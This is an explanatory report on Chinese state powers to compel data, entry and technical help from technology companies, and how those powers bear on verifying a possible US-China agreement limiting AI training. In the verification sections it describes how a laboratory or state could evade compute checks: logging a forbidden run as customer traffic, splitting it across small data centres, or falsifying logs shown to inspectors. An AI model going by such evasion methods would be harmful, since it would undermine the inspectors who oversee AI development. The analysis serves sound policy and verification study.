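# Chinese state powers to compel access to technology companies, and what they mean for verifying AI agreements

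## Which Chinese institutions and laws are involved, and what would AI inspectors need?

Compelled access is a state's power to make a company hand over data, open its premises or give technical help. Most states have it in some form. In China, security and data laws passed since 2014 give this power to the police, the intelligence services and several regulators, and leave companies few ways to contest a demand.

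Foreign governments have mostly worried about these laws when buying Chinese telecoms equipment or letting Chinese apps hold their citizens' data. More recently, the laws have also become relevant to AI agreements. If China, the United States and perhaps others agreed to limit the development of the most powerful AI systems, someone would have to check that Chinese companies complied. A government that can enter a data centre and read its records is well placed to do that checking, and also to decide what a foreign inspector sees.

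### Who can make demands of a company

China's state security and public security organs hold the strongest powers. The state security organs are the Ministry of State Security and its local bureaus, China's main civilian intelligence service, which also hunts foreign spies inside the country. The public security organs are the Ministry of Public Security and the local police. Article 42 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), available in English from DigiChina, allows both to collect intelligence, investigate, question, detain and arrest. "Relevant military bodies" have corresponding powers. An AI company may therefore have to answer to either service, and in some matters to the armed forces.

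The regulators rely mainly on licences, inspections and fines. The Cyberspace Administration of China supervises online content, personal data, data exports and generative AI services. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the "industry ministry") supervises telecoms networks and the businesses that run data centres. The National Security Law makes every central department responsible for security work in its own field, so these regulators can also make demands on national security grounds, although neither is a security service.

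These two regulators would probably be involved in any AI agreement. Both were among the supporting agencies in earlier AI talks with Washington, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the agencies' mandates overlap and suggests that bureaucratic capacity may be the more immediate constraint on the new dialogue. Because of this overlap, an inspector with permission from one ministry may still need approval from another.

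The Communist Party stands above all of these institutions. The National Security Law puts security work under Party leadership and has a central leading body set policy and coordinate the departments. Party and state are especially hard to distinguish in internet regulation, where the Cyberspace Administration and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission are one organisation with two names. The legislative record in NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* shows that this organisation, under its Party name, was one of two principal drafters of the law's latest amendment, along with a commission of the national legislature. Agencies might well quarrel with each other over jurisdiction, but they are much less likely to hold out against a decision by the Party leadership.

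### The ranks of Chinese rules

Chinese rules come in ranks, and each must conform to those above it.

Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank highest after the constitution. Administrative regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next, followed by the measures and rules of individual ministries and agencies, such as the Cyberspace Administration's rules on data exports. Below these are the internal rules, notices and instructions that an agency writes for its own officials and often does not publish. They are not formally legislation, but they can determine what an official does in practice.

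Lower-ranking rules matter so much because the laws are short and general. If an officer wants a company's training records, someone has to decide who signs the demand, how long the company has to respond, whether the officer may copy everything or only the relevant files, and who hears a complaint. If the law doesn't cover one of these points, a regulation or an internal rule has to, or the officer decides.

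The National Intelligence Law is the standard example. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, found that it defines neither "intelligence" nor "intelligence work". It lets the authorities punish people who "obstruct" intelligence work, but doesn't distinguish obstruction from failure to help. Tanner, a political scientist and former analyst for the US government, compared it with Executive Order 12333, the main American order on intelligence gathering, which contains detailed definitions, limits and prohibitions. A draft of the Chinese law from May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those with a duty to assist. The final text dropped the word but kept "organisations", and Tanner doubted that foreign businesses had gained much from the change.

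He expected the detail to come later, in implementing regulations, judicial explanations or Party directives, and warned that officials might keep such rules secret or restrict them to "internal circulation". This was a forecast about one statute, made less than a month after it passed, but the problem is general. A foreign lawyer who can read only the statute cannot tell whether unpublished rules widen a power or narrow it, for instance by requiring a senior official's approval before anyone enters a company's premises.

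Some of these powers are less hidden than others. The public had about three and a half weeks to discuss the intelligence law. The recent Cybersecurity Law amendment went through two rounds of public consultation, in September 2022 and in March and April 2025, before the bill reached the legislature, according to NPC Observer. Companies therefore know much more about what the internet regulator expects of them than about how the intelligence service uses its powers.

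### The six main laws

Tanner treats the first five laws below as one package, which the leadership under Xi Jinping drafted to give security work a firmer legal basis and to make citizens and companies cooperate with it. The sixth law came later. *Safeguarding Our Future*, a June 2023 bulletin from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, covers most of the same laws. It is a warning to businesses and includes a notice that readers should not rely on it as legal analysis.

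- Counter-Espionage Law (2014; revised with effect from 1 July 2023): sets duties to prevent spying, which since the revision can involve any data related to national security.
- National Security Law (1 July 2015): makes protecting national security a duty of every citizen, company and organisation.
- Counter-Terrorism Law (2015): obliges telecoms and internet companies to give technical help, including decryption, in terrorism cases.
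- Cybersecurity Law (adopted 7 November 2016, in force 1 June 2017; amended with effect from 1 January 2026): sets the duties of "network operators".
- National Intelligence Law (27 June 2017): obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work.
- Data Security Law (2021): grades data by its importance to the state and restricts the export of "important data".

A "network operator" is anyone who owns or runs a network or provides services through one, which includes almost every technology company. "Important data" is a legal category for data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest.

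Some Chinese laws give officials access to companies. The data laws also control what may leave the country, and ODNI reads the Data Security Law as allowing Beijing to refuse foreign governments' requests for data. An international inspector would encounter both the access powers and the limits on data leaving China.

### What checking an AI agreement would involve

As of December 2026, China and the United States have no agreement to limit AI, and neither government has announced a cap on training or a right to inspect. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, in near-identical statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China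 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After he and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work. The two leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

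The evidence on what inspectors would need therefore comes from design studies. One of the fullest, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), examines how the American and Chinese governments could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. It defines verification as any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Most of its proposals start from computing hardware. Developing a powerful model takes a large training run, which is a long computation on thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can make these chips, and inspectors can count them because they are physical objects.

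The process would begin with declarations, which are a state's formal statements of what it has and does, and which inspectors then check. Here, a declaration would list data centres, the chips in each, and any training run above an agreed size. The government would have to get this information from its own companies, and compelled access would be one way to do so.

Next, inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart thought that this could start immediately, whereas most of the more technical methods in their study first needed years of research. But the host state, the country being inspected, would have to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings.

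Counting chips does not show what they have been computing. For that, inspectors would need logs, the records of which job ran on which chips and for how long. The reasoning is a kind of bookkeeping. A data centre with *N* chips has *N × T* chip-hours available over *T* hours. Say that inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for *V* of those chip-hours, perhaps by re-running a sample of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trust. If the smallest forbidden training run takes *C* chip-hours, the data centre is in the clear when

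*N × T − V < C*

A hypothetical site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 6.8 million, only 0.4 million remain unexplained, so a forbidden run that needs 2 million could not have happened there that month. But five such sites together would have 2 million unexplained chip-hours, enough to hide the run, and so would one site over five months. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres and make demands well beyond a few famous laboratories.

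Interviews with staff can cover what the logs leave out, such as undeclared projects. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective and note that both have strong precedent. The value of interviews depends on whether engineers can answer foreign inspectors truthfully without breaching a secrecy duty in China.

Finally, each state would keep watching the other from outside, using satellites, signals interception and any other methods that don't require the other's permission. Arms controllers call these methods national technical means. Satellite images can reveal a large building with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers of an old one. Scher and Thiergart also expect hidden data centres to be hard to find, so they would rather track the chips from the factory onwards.

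Of these sources of information, only national technical means can work without the host's cooperation. The others depend on premises, records or people under Chinese jurisdiction.

### Company-level and state-directed violations

An agreement can be violated in two ways that call for different checks. In a company-level violation, a company breaks the rules and hides it from its own government and from foreigners. For example, a laboratory might run a forbidden training job at night on rented chips and log it as customer traffic. In a state-directed violation, the government orders the breach or knowingly conceals it. A ministry might have the same laboratory train the same model for the armed forces, then help it falsify the logs shown to inspectors.

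Against a cheating company, the host government's police and regulators are on the inspectors' side, and the more they can demand the better. In a state-directed violation, they use the same powers over the company to work against the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart do not use these terms, but they design for the second case. They assume that attempts to defeat verification come from well-resourced states, and they leave less capable adversaries and domestic regulation largely to later work. That assumption is sensible for testing whether a method is strong enough, but it leaves open how much a host government could contribute when it honestly wants its companies to comply.

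From outside, a company's own breach may look identical to one directed by the state, because a gap of 0.4 million chip-hours would be the same whether a manager or a minister was responsible. A company's breach also becomes state-directed if the government discovers it and decides to keep quiet.

A city government may protect an important employer from Beijing's inspectors as well as from foreign ones. The National Security Law forbids late or false reporting of security information and requires local governments to report security incidents to higher authorities, but they may not comply. As long as the central government does not know about it, a breach hidden this way is best grouped with company-level breaches, because Beijing is also being deceived and still has a reason to use its powers to investigate.

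## What can the Chinese state lawfully demand from a technology company?

The police and the state security organs can lawfully demand almost any record that a technology company keeps in China, and in many cases can enter the building to get it. Regulators have narrower powers, mostly for checking network and data security. The laws differ in the purpose they require, who must approve the demand and the penalty for refusing. An agency that wanted to know how a laboratory had used its chips would have to use powers that lawmakers wrote to deal with spies, criminals and hackers.

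### Help, entry and requisition for intelligence work

The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) has the widest wording. Article 5 reserves the law's powers for the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the public security organs and military intelligence. Ordinary police stations and the Cyberspace Administration can't use them, although other state bodies must work closely with the intelligence agencies.

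Article 7 gives every organisation and citizen a general duty to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Lawyers dispute how much this obliges a company to do. Article 14 lets an agency make a specific request for whatever support, assistance and cooperation its work needs. It doesn't mention a written order, a deadline or a senior official's signature. The final text dropped the draft's word "enterprises", but a company is still an organisation. Tanner added that officers could also approach its staff as "individuals" or "citizens".

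Article 16 matters more for a data centre. It allows intelligence officers on a task to enter places with restricted access, question people and organisations, and read or collect files, materials and other items. They must show identification and have approval under state rules, but the article doesn't specify which official grants it. Tanner noted that article 16 covers any individual, whereas articles 7 and 14 refer to citizens. Officers could therefore question a foreign engineer working at a Chinese laboratory.

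Article 17 lets officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings belonging to companies or individuals, or take priority in using them. If necessary, they may set up their own workspace and equipment there. Once the task is over, they must return the property or restore it to its earlier condition, pay for its use and compensate the owner for losses. Article 15 allows agencies, after strict approval procedures, to use "technical reconnaissance", the usual Chinese legal term for covert surveillance such as interception, so they may not need the company's help.

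These articles apply only when the officer is doing intelligence work, which the law doesn't define. Article 2 links intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, which Tanner thought could cover almost any economic, social or technological issue. If the leadership regarded advanced AI as a security matter, an intelligence agency could probably justify questions about a training run. Tanner also pointed out that much of the power to enter and search was already in the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law. He thought the main change in the 2017 law was that companies and citizens had to help the state gather intelligence, whereas the older law had mostly made them help stop foreign spies.

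Article 27 lets anyone report an intelligence agency or officer for exceeding or abusing their powers. The body that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and nobody may retaliate. But the article doesn't suspend the agency's demand in the meantime, and Tanner found no procedure for suspending it or for suing. He thought companies might have to complain to the same agencies that had made the demand.

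### Technical support and inspections under the Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law gives the police and regulators more specific powers over networks. Its latest amendment increased most of the relevant article numbers by two. The old numbers, used in older commentary, are in brackets below.

The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law did little to widen the state's access to companies. According to *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, network operators' obligations are unchanged and the main changes concern liability. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes higher fines, a wider reach over conduct abroad and a new article 20 on AI. Article 20 promises state support for AI research, training data and computing infrastructure. It also commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and security supervision, but it doesn't give any agency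 a right to enter an AI laboratory or read its records.

The main duty to help is in article 30 (28), which requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the public security and state security organs when these are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. The article doesn't specify an approving official or define technical support. Help with searching a server or explaining a log format would surely count. Decryption is less certain because article 30 doesn't mention it, while the Counter-Terrorism Law does for terrorism cases.

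Regulators rely on article 51 (49), which requires network operators to cooperate with lawful inspections by the cyberspace authorities and other relevant departments. The article is in the chapter on personal data and online content, next to a rule on handling users' complaints. A regulator could use it to ask how a company removes banned posts or protects customer data. To ask how many chips a company used to train a model, the regulator would need another rule making that a lawful subject of inspection.

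Some further provisions determine what inspectors will find when they arrive, and which companies they can test:

- Article 23 (21) obliges network operators to record the running of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep the relevant network logs for at least six months.
- Article 39 (37) requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store in China the personal information and important data that they collect or generate there. They need a security assessment before sending any of it abroad.
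- Article 41 (39) has the Cyberspace Administration coordinate spot checks on the security of critical information infrastructure. Where necessary, it can hire a cybersecurity firm to do the testing.
- Article 58 (56) lets provincial or higher authorities call in a company's head for an interview if they find a serious security risk or an incident.

Critical information infrastructure means systems that could severely harm national security, the economy or the public if they failed or leaked data. The law lists sectors such as telecommunications, energy and finance, and leaves the exact scope to the State Council. A big cloud provider may well qualify, but a laboratory that only does research might not. If it didn't, the spot checks and the storage rule in article 39 would not apply to it.

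The six-month rule is also of limited use to inspectors. A network log might show who connected to a server and when the server was running, but inspectors would want much more than that from training logs. Some records of the cluster's operation might count as both network logs and training logs, but article 23 doesn't clearly oblige a laboratory to keep a full history of its training runs. Even where the article applies, the company may delete the logs after six months.

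### The new police inspection rules

Until 1 October 2026, the police inspected internet companies under a 2018 decree of the Ministry of Public Security, translated in DigiChina's *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018). The ministry then replaced the decree with new rules, in 23 articles, on "cyberspace security" inspections. The state news agency Xinhua summarised them in *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026).

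The new measures cover network operators and anyone who processes data or personal information. *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection* (2026), a notice from USITO, a trade association for American technology companies, says they also cover suppliers of network products and services. An AI laboratory would fall into several of these categories. *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reports that the police now have more explicit power to examine algorithms.

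Police officers may patrol online, check facts on site, make routine visits or run special campaigns. They may also test a company's systems remotely by looking for vulnerabilities or attempting a break-in (penetration testing). According to Xinhua, only the police of a prefecture-level city or a higher authority may organise these tests. Before an on-site inspection, the police must tell the cyberspace authorities and the company's industry regulator, and should try to inspect jointly with them. Afterwards the police can press the company to fix problems, send it a formal notice or impose a penalty.

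Many of these details are meant to reduce the burden on companies, and Xinhua presents them that way. They also make the measures a better model for routine checks than the intelligence law, because a company can learn in advance who may come and what they will look at. But the inspectors check whether a company has met its existing legal security duties, and the measures do not by themselves create a duty to stay below a computing limit.

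### Data for security cases and criminal investigations

Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) is the most direct route to a company's files. When a public security or state security organ needs data to protect national security or investigate a crime, the organisations and individuals concerned must cooperate. The organ must complete "strict approval formalities" under state rules and obtain the data lawfully.

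Article 35 requires "strict approval formalities" but leaves other state rules to define them. The article doesn't mention a judge or a court order, so the approval is internal to the executive.

Only the police and state security can use article 35. The Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry would have to rely on inspections or on reports that companies must already send them. Article 30 of the Data Security Law, for instance, requires processors of important data to assess their risks regularly and send the results to regulators. The reports must list the types and amounts of important data and describe how the company processes it. According to Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules*, the Cyberspace Administration issued detailed rules on these assessments in June 2026, the first of their kind that it has co-signed with the industry and police ministries.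 Regulators could learn a good deal from these reports about a laboratory's training data, as long as officials class that data as important, but the reports don't have to cover chips.

### Equipment and files in counter-espionage cases

The National People's Congress's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out procedure more precisely. State security organs are mainly responsible for enforcing it, and nearly every intrusive step needs approval from the head of a state security organ in a city divided into districts, or from someone higher. Such cities are roughly at the prefecture level, so the approval need not come from the central government.

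With that approval, officers on a counter-espionage task may examine a company's electronic equipment, facilities, programs and tools under article 25. If they find a danger to national security, they order the company to fix it. If the company refuses or the danger remains, they may seal or seize the equipment, which could include a laboratory's servers, until the problem is fixed.

Article 26 lets officers read and obtain documents, data, materials and other items, again with city-level approval, and companies must cooperate. They may not go beyond what the task requires. When officers suspect that someone is using premises or property for spying, articles 28 and 30 let them search the place and then seal, seize or freeze what they find. They may not seal, seize or freeze property unrelated to the case.

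Article 31 requires at least two officers to take part and to show their work certificates and the relevant legal documents. They must record important searches and seizures in full on audio and video. The National Intelligence Law has no comparable requirements for entry under its article 16. Since July 2024, the Ministry of State Security's own procedural rules for administrative and criminal cases have also governed how its officers carry out such steps.

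Article 32 makes the most direct demand in any of these laws. When a state security organ investigates espionage or collects evidence of it, the people and organisations concerned must provide information truthfully and "may not refuse". Officers can also summon a suspected violator for questioning for up to eight hours, or up to 24 in complex cases. The ministry can bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they might harm national security once abroad.

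These powers depend on a link to spying, but that link can be easy to find. The law's definition of espionage includes illegally providing foreigners with documents or data "related to national security or interests", whether or not a foreign spy agency is involved. A laboratory that secretly breaks a limit on training has not obviously done that. But if one of its engineers tries to sell the resulting model abroad, state security could open a case and use all of these powers.

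### What officials may do with the information

The laws also restrict how agencies use what they collect, which affects whether China could use it in an international declaration.

The strictest limit on regulators is article 32 (30) of the Cybersecurity Law, which lets the cyberspace authorities and other departments use information from their cybersecurity work only to protect cybersecurity. On its plain wording, an official who copied a cluster's records during a network inspection couldn't use them to check whether the company had exceeded a training limit. To use the records that way, the government would have to make a new rule or collect them under another power. Article 32 probably has less effect on article 30 demands from the police and state security, since those serve national security and criminal investigation rather than cybersecurity.

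Article 11 of the Counter-Espionage Law similarly lets officers use the information they obtain about people and organisations only for counter-espionage work. The Data Security Law is looser. Its article 38 lets state organs collect and use data only as far as their statutory duties require, so they may be able to reuse data that a second duty also requires. The National Intelligence Law forbids officers to abuse their powers or leak secrets, but it doesn't limit their use of information to the task they collected it for.

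Confidentiality rules are more uniform. Article 47 (45) of the Cybersecurity Law requires supervising departments and their staff to protect personal information and trade secrets, and the other laws and the new police measures contain similar duties. A company could invoke any of them if an official passed its source code to a competitor. But these duties begin only once the official has the material, so they don't entitle a company to keep a trade secret from the state.

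Officials who break the rules face discipline, or criminal charges in serious cases. Article 75 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, for example, provides for disciplining those responsible when a department uses inspection data for another purpose. The article does not require the department to delete its copies of the data or pay the company.

### What a refusal costs

Article 70 of the amended Cybersecurity Law (formerly part of article 69) sets the penalty for refusing to support the police or state security. It is easy to miss in English because the translation by Georgetown University's CSET (2026), a research centre on security and technology, omits the article and misnumbers several of those that follow. The Japanese translation in *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026), published by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, includes it, as does a machine translation hosted by NIAID, an American health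 research institute.

Article 70 covers companies that refuse or obstruct a lawful inspection, and companies that refuse technical support to the public security or state security organs. The authorities first order the company to comply. If it still refuses, or if the case is serious, they fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan and fine the managers and staff directly responsible 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each.

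Article 48 of the Data Security Law sets the same amounts for refusing a demand under article 35, but the company's fine comes with the first warning. A company that changes its mind after being told to comply could therefore avoid a fine under the Cybersecurity Law but still owe one under the Data Security Law.

| Power | Who may use it | Purpose | Approval named in the law | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
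| National Intelligence Law, articles 14 and 16 | State security, police intelligence branches, military intelligence | Intelligence work (undefined) | None for requests; approval under state rules for entry | For obstruction, a warning or up to 15 days' detention; prosecution if it is a crime |
| Cybersecurity Law, article 30 | Police and state security | National security and criminal investigation | None | Order to comply, then 50,000–500,000 yuan |
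| Cybersecurity Law, article 51 | Cyberspace authorities and other regulators | Inspections under the law | None | Order to comply, then 50,000–500,000 yuan |
| Data Security Law, article 35 | Police and state security | National security and criminal investigation | "Strict approval formalities" | Warning and 50,000–500,000 yuan at once |
| Counter-Espionage Law, articles 25 and 26 | State security | Counter-espionage | Head of a city-level or higher state security organ | For data, the Data Security Law's penalties; for equipment left unsafe, sealing or seizure |

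At the April 2026 exchange rate, 500,000 yuan was about $74,000, a trivial sum for a company that buys AI chips by the thousand. The same Cybersecurity Law punishes some failures to remove banned content with up to 10 million yuan, twenty times as much. It also lets the authorities close the website or revoke the business licence in those cases, which Article 70 does not. The 2025 amendment raised the top fine for an ordinary operator that neglects its security duties from 100,000 to 2 million yuan, as the Library of Congress notes, but the higher fine is for grave consequences such as a large data leak, not for refusing the police.

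Under article 28 of the National Intelligence Law, someone who obstructs intelligence work may face discipline at work, a warning or up to 15 days in detention, and prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. The state security organs can order the detention themselves, so the agency whose request a manager refused may also detain the manager. Leaking secrets about intelligence work carries the same maximum detention, so an employee who complies with a demand and then tells a journalist about it could also be detained.

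### An example: training logs, chips and model weights

Suppose a private laboratory in Hangzhou has trained a large model in its own data centre, and officials suspect the training run exceeded a limit in an international agreement. They want the training logs, a list of the chips on site and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves). Nobody suspects the laboratory of spying, and its data centre doesn't count as critical information infrastructure.

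The training logs are the easiest item to obtain. They are electronic data, so the police or state security can demand them under article 35 of the Data Security Law if the matter concerns national security or a crime. Unless China had made it a crime for a company to break the international agreement, the officers would have to rely on national security. That should not be difficult if the government had signed the agreement for security reasons. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law would let the officers require an engineer to explain what the logs mean.

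The Cyberspace Administration would have a harder time. It could inspect the laboratory's network security and ask for the network logs that article 23 requires. If those logs showed a month of heavy traffic between thousands of chips, officials might guess that a large run had taken place. But they would be using a cybersecurity inspection to enforce a computing limit, which article 32 appears to forbid. None of these articles clearly makes it an offence for the laboratory to fail to keep proper training logs.

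A chip inventory is harder to demand lawfully. If the laboratory already has a list, article 35 covers it as data. But the article doesn't oblige anyone to draw up a new list, and a list doesn't prove that the chips are in the building, so someone has to go in and count them. Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law allows entry, but only for intelligence work by an intelligence agency. Article 25 of the Counter-Espionage Law lets state security examine equipment, but only on a counter-espionage task. The police could make an on-site visit under their new measures and would see the racks, although their official purpose would be to check security.

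If the laboratory rents its chips, the data centre's owner holds the hardware records and the laboratory holds the records of what it ran. Both are network operators, so the police can demand support from each, but the police must know that both exist. A laboratory that has spread its work over several small data centres may have left part of the evidence with companies that don't know what their customer was training.

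Weights are easy to copy, since a model with a trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. As a file, the weights fall under article 35 of the Data Security Law, just as the logs do. Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law also covers files and materials if an intelligence agency makes the request. Neither law allows a company to refuse on the ground that the weights are its most valuable trade secret.

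A company's best argument against handing over a model's weights is Article 38 of the Data Security Law, which lets state organs collect only the data they need for their duties. Officials who want to know how much computing a training run used can often learn that from logs, without a copy of the finished model. The agency might reply that it needs the weights to test whether the model matches the logs. Article 38 doesn't settle who is right, and Article 35 doesn't require a court to resolve the disagreement before the company has to hand over the weights.

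"Technical support" under article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law is a poor basis for taking the weights outright. Loading a model onto a police computer is technical support in the ordinary sense, but giving the police a permanent copy looks more like a transfer of property. The requisition power in article 17 of the National Intelligence Law is also a poor fit. It lists vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and it is written for property that the state will give back. An agency could return a drive containing the weights and still keep a copy.

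The same gap matters if officials want to use the model rather than just inspect it. No article in these laws plainly lets a ministry take the laboratory's model for general use. The ministry could more easily buy access or sign a contract, and article 12 of the National Intelligence Law lets the intelligence agencies form cooperative relationships with organisations and entrust work to them.

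## Can a company refuse?

None of China's main security and data laws gives a technology company a clear right to refuse a demand from the police or the state security organs, and the company cannot ask an independent judge to rule before it complies. It can still argue with officials, stall them and sometimes hand over less than they asked for. Lawyers disagree about how much the laws require companies to do. Evidence about companies that resisted is patchy, and most of it concerns regulators and commercial data, not the intelligence services.

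### The argument over article 7

Lawyers have argued most about article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, the general duty to support intelligence work. Tanner reads it as a new duty to help gather intelligence, and he found nothing in the law that lets a person or company refuse to answer questions or deny access. China's Criminal Procedure Law, he noted, requires people to answer police questions truthfully and gives them no right to silence, but he thought it unclear whether intelligence officers could now demand answers in the same way. He also wondered how hard a company's Chinese lawyers would push back, because rules from 2016 let the authorities punish lawyers for statements or actions that seem to threaten national security.

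Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, thinks foreigners have made too much of article 7. In a 2024 essay on China Law Translate, the translation site he founded, he argued that the article has no enforcement clause, so a company that merely fails to help commits no offence under it. The duty also applies only "in accordance with law", which he considers a real limit. He thinks the article is probably about counter-intelligence, so citizens are expected to help catch foreign spies, not to spy themselves.

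Daum's best point is probably that the law sets no penalty for refusing, but a manager can't be sure officials won't treat a refusal as obstruction. The phrase "in accordance with law" is also a weaker limit than it looks if the other laws are just as vague. On counter-intelligence, Tanner can cite articles 2 to 4, which describe intelligence work as collecting open or secret information at home and abroad.

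Much of this dispute is irrelevant to an AI laboratory in China, because the police can instead demand a domestic company's training logs under the data and cybersecurity laws, which carry fines. The dispute matters a great deal to a foreign phone company worried about its Chinese supplier.

Daum also grants that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request, whatever article 7 means. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes the 2017 law as codifying existing practice, along with some new principles. If that is right, Chinese companies were helping the intelligence services before they had a written duty to, and a narrow reading of that duty would not free them from having to help.

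Besides complaining, a company that thinks a demand is unlawful can ask a higher agency to review it or, in some cases, sue, but neither step normally suspends the demand. In a 2018 interpretation of the Administrative Litigation Law, the Supreme People's Court told judges not to hear suits over steps that the police and state security organs take under the Criminal Procedure Law, so a company's position is weakest in criminal and espionage cases.

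### Huawei's legal opinion and the government's assurances

Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, made the best-known attempt to show that a Chinese company can refuse. In August 2018 Australia kept it out of the country's 5G networks, citing concern about suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" (quoted in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*). Huawei replied that Chinese law does not authorise the government to make telecoms firms install backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or listening devices.

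Huawei was relying on an opinion that two lawyers at Zhong Lun, a large Beijing law firm, had submitted to the American telecoms regulator in May 2018. Their central claim, according to the Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, was that Huawei has no duty to plant backdoors because no law empowers the authorities to demand them. Huawei then had the London firm Clifford Chance review the opinion. Clifford Chance said the opinion "provides a sound analysis", but that the firm was not authorised to advise on Chinese law.

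Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* objects that Huawei's publicity in Poland presented this material as "independent legal opinions". Clifford Chance's review includes a disclaimer that readers should not treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law, and Zhong Lun's managing partner is also deputy secretary of the firm's Party organisation. These facts are reasons for caution, but they don't show that the lawyers misread the statutes.

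They may well have read the laws correctly. None of the main laws mentions backdoors. The closest provision is article 18 of the Counter-Terrorism Law, which creates a duty to help in terrorism cases, including by giving the police and state security "technical interfaces". A permanent interface for the police is much like a backdoor, but Huawei could answer that it mostly sells equipment and doesn't run the networks.

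In a long reply in 2019, Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, found the opinion unconvincing, mainly because he thought it answered the wrong question. "China is a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power," he says in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*. By this he means a state whose ruling party stands above the courts and the statutes. He adds that officials have many ways to put pressure on a company or a person besides criminal prosecution.

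Clarke's argument is hard to test, since almost any behaviour by a company would be consistent with it. If a company refuses and nothing happens, perhaps the Party didn't care enough to insist. But he is right that a list of statutory powers can't answer Australia's concern, which was about orders given outside the law. Daum and Clarke disagree about the value of reading the statutes closely, but they expect much the same outcome when a security officer makes a request that the leadership cares strongly about.

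The Chinese government denies making such requests for foreign data. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson has said Chinese institutions don't require backdoors, and Huawei presented this as an official "clarification" of the law, according to Sinopsis. In another statement, which TikTok later quoted to Irish regulators, the government said China "has not asked and will not ask" companies or individuals for data stored abroad through backdoors or by breaking local laws. In its Global Data Security Initiative of September 2020, China likewise asked states not to obtain data located in another country through companies or individuals without that country's permission.

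Beijing has good reason to say this. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, argues that article 7 led other countries to scrutinise Chinese citizens and companies of every kind. But these assurances are statements of policy, and a company couldn't cite a spokesperson's answer as a legal ground for refusing an order. The assurances also cover only data held abroad, so they don't help a company whose records are in China.

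### Does the duty follow a company abroad?

The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling wrote in a 2019 memorandum that the National Intelligence Law could apply to a Chinese group's subsidiaries abroad and to Chinese citizens wherever they live. A subsidiary in Stockholm is legally a Swedish company, but its Chinese parent is an "organisation" under Chinese law and can give it instructions.

Foreign companies that employ people in China face the same difficulty. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which produced ODNI's 2023 bulletin, warned that China's laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist its intelligence services. Refusing a request is risky for an engineer in Shanghai, even though it poses little risk to the company's headquarters abroad.

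TikTok has made the fullest case against this broad view, in a dispute with Ireland's data protection regulator that began in 2021 and was still unresolved in the summer of 2026.

### The TikTok case

TikTok belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance but doesn't offer its app in China. It told the regulator that it kept European users' data in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia, and that staff of ByteDance companies in China could open it remotely. Under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, such remote access counts as a transfer to China. Unless the EU has officially found a country's data protection adequate, a company sending data there generally has to ensure that the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. TikTok relied on standard contracts between its Irish company and the Chinese ones, plus extra safeguards.

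The Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025) contains the regulator's decision of 30 April 2025 and long extracts from TikTok's arguments. The decision covers data transfers from July 2020 to May 2023.

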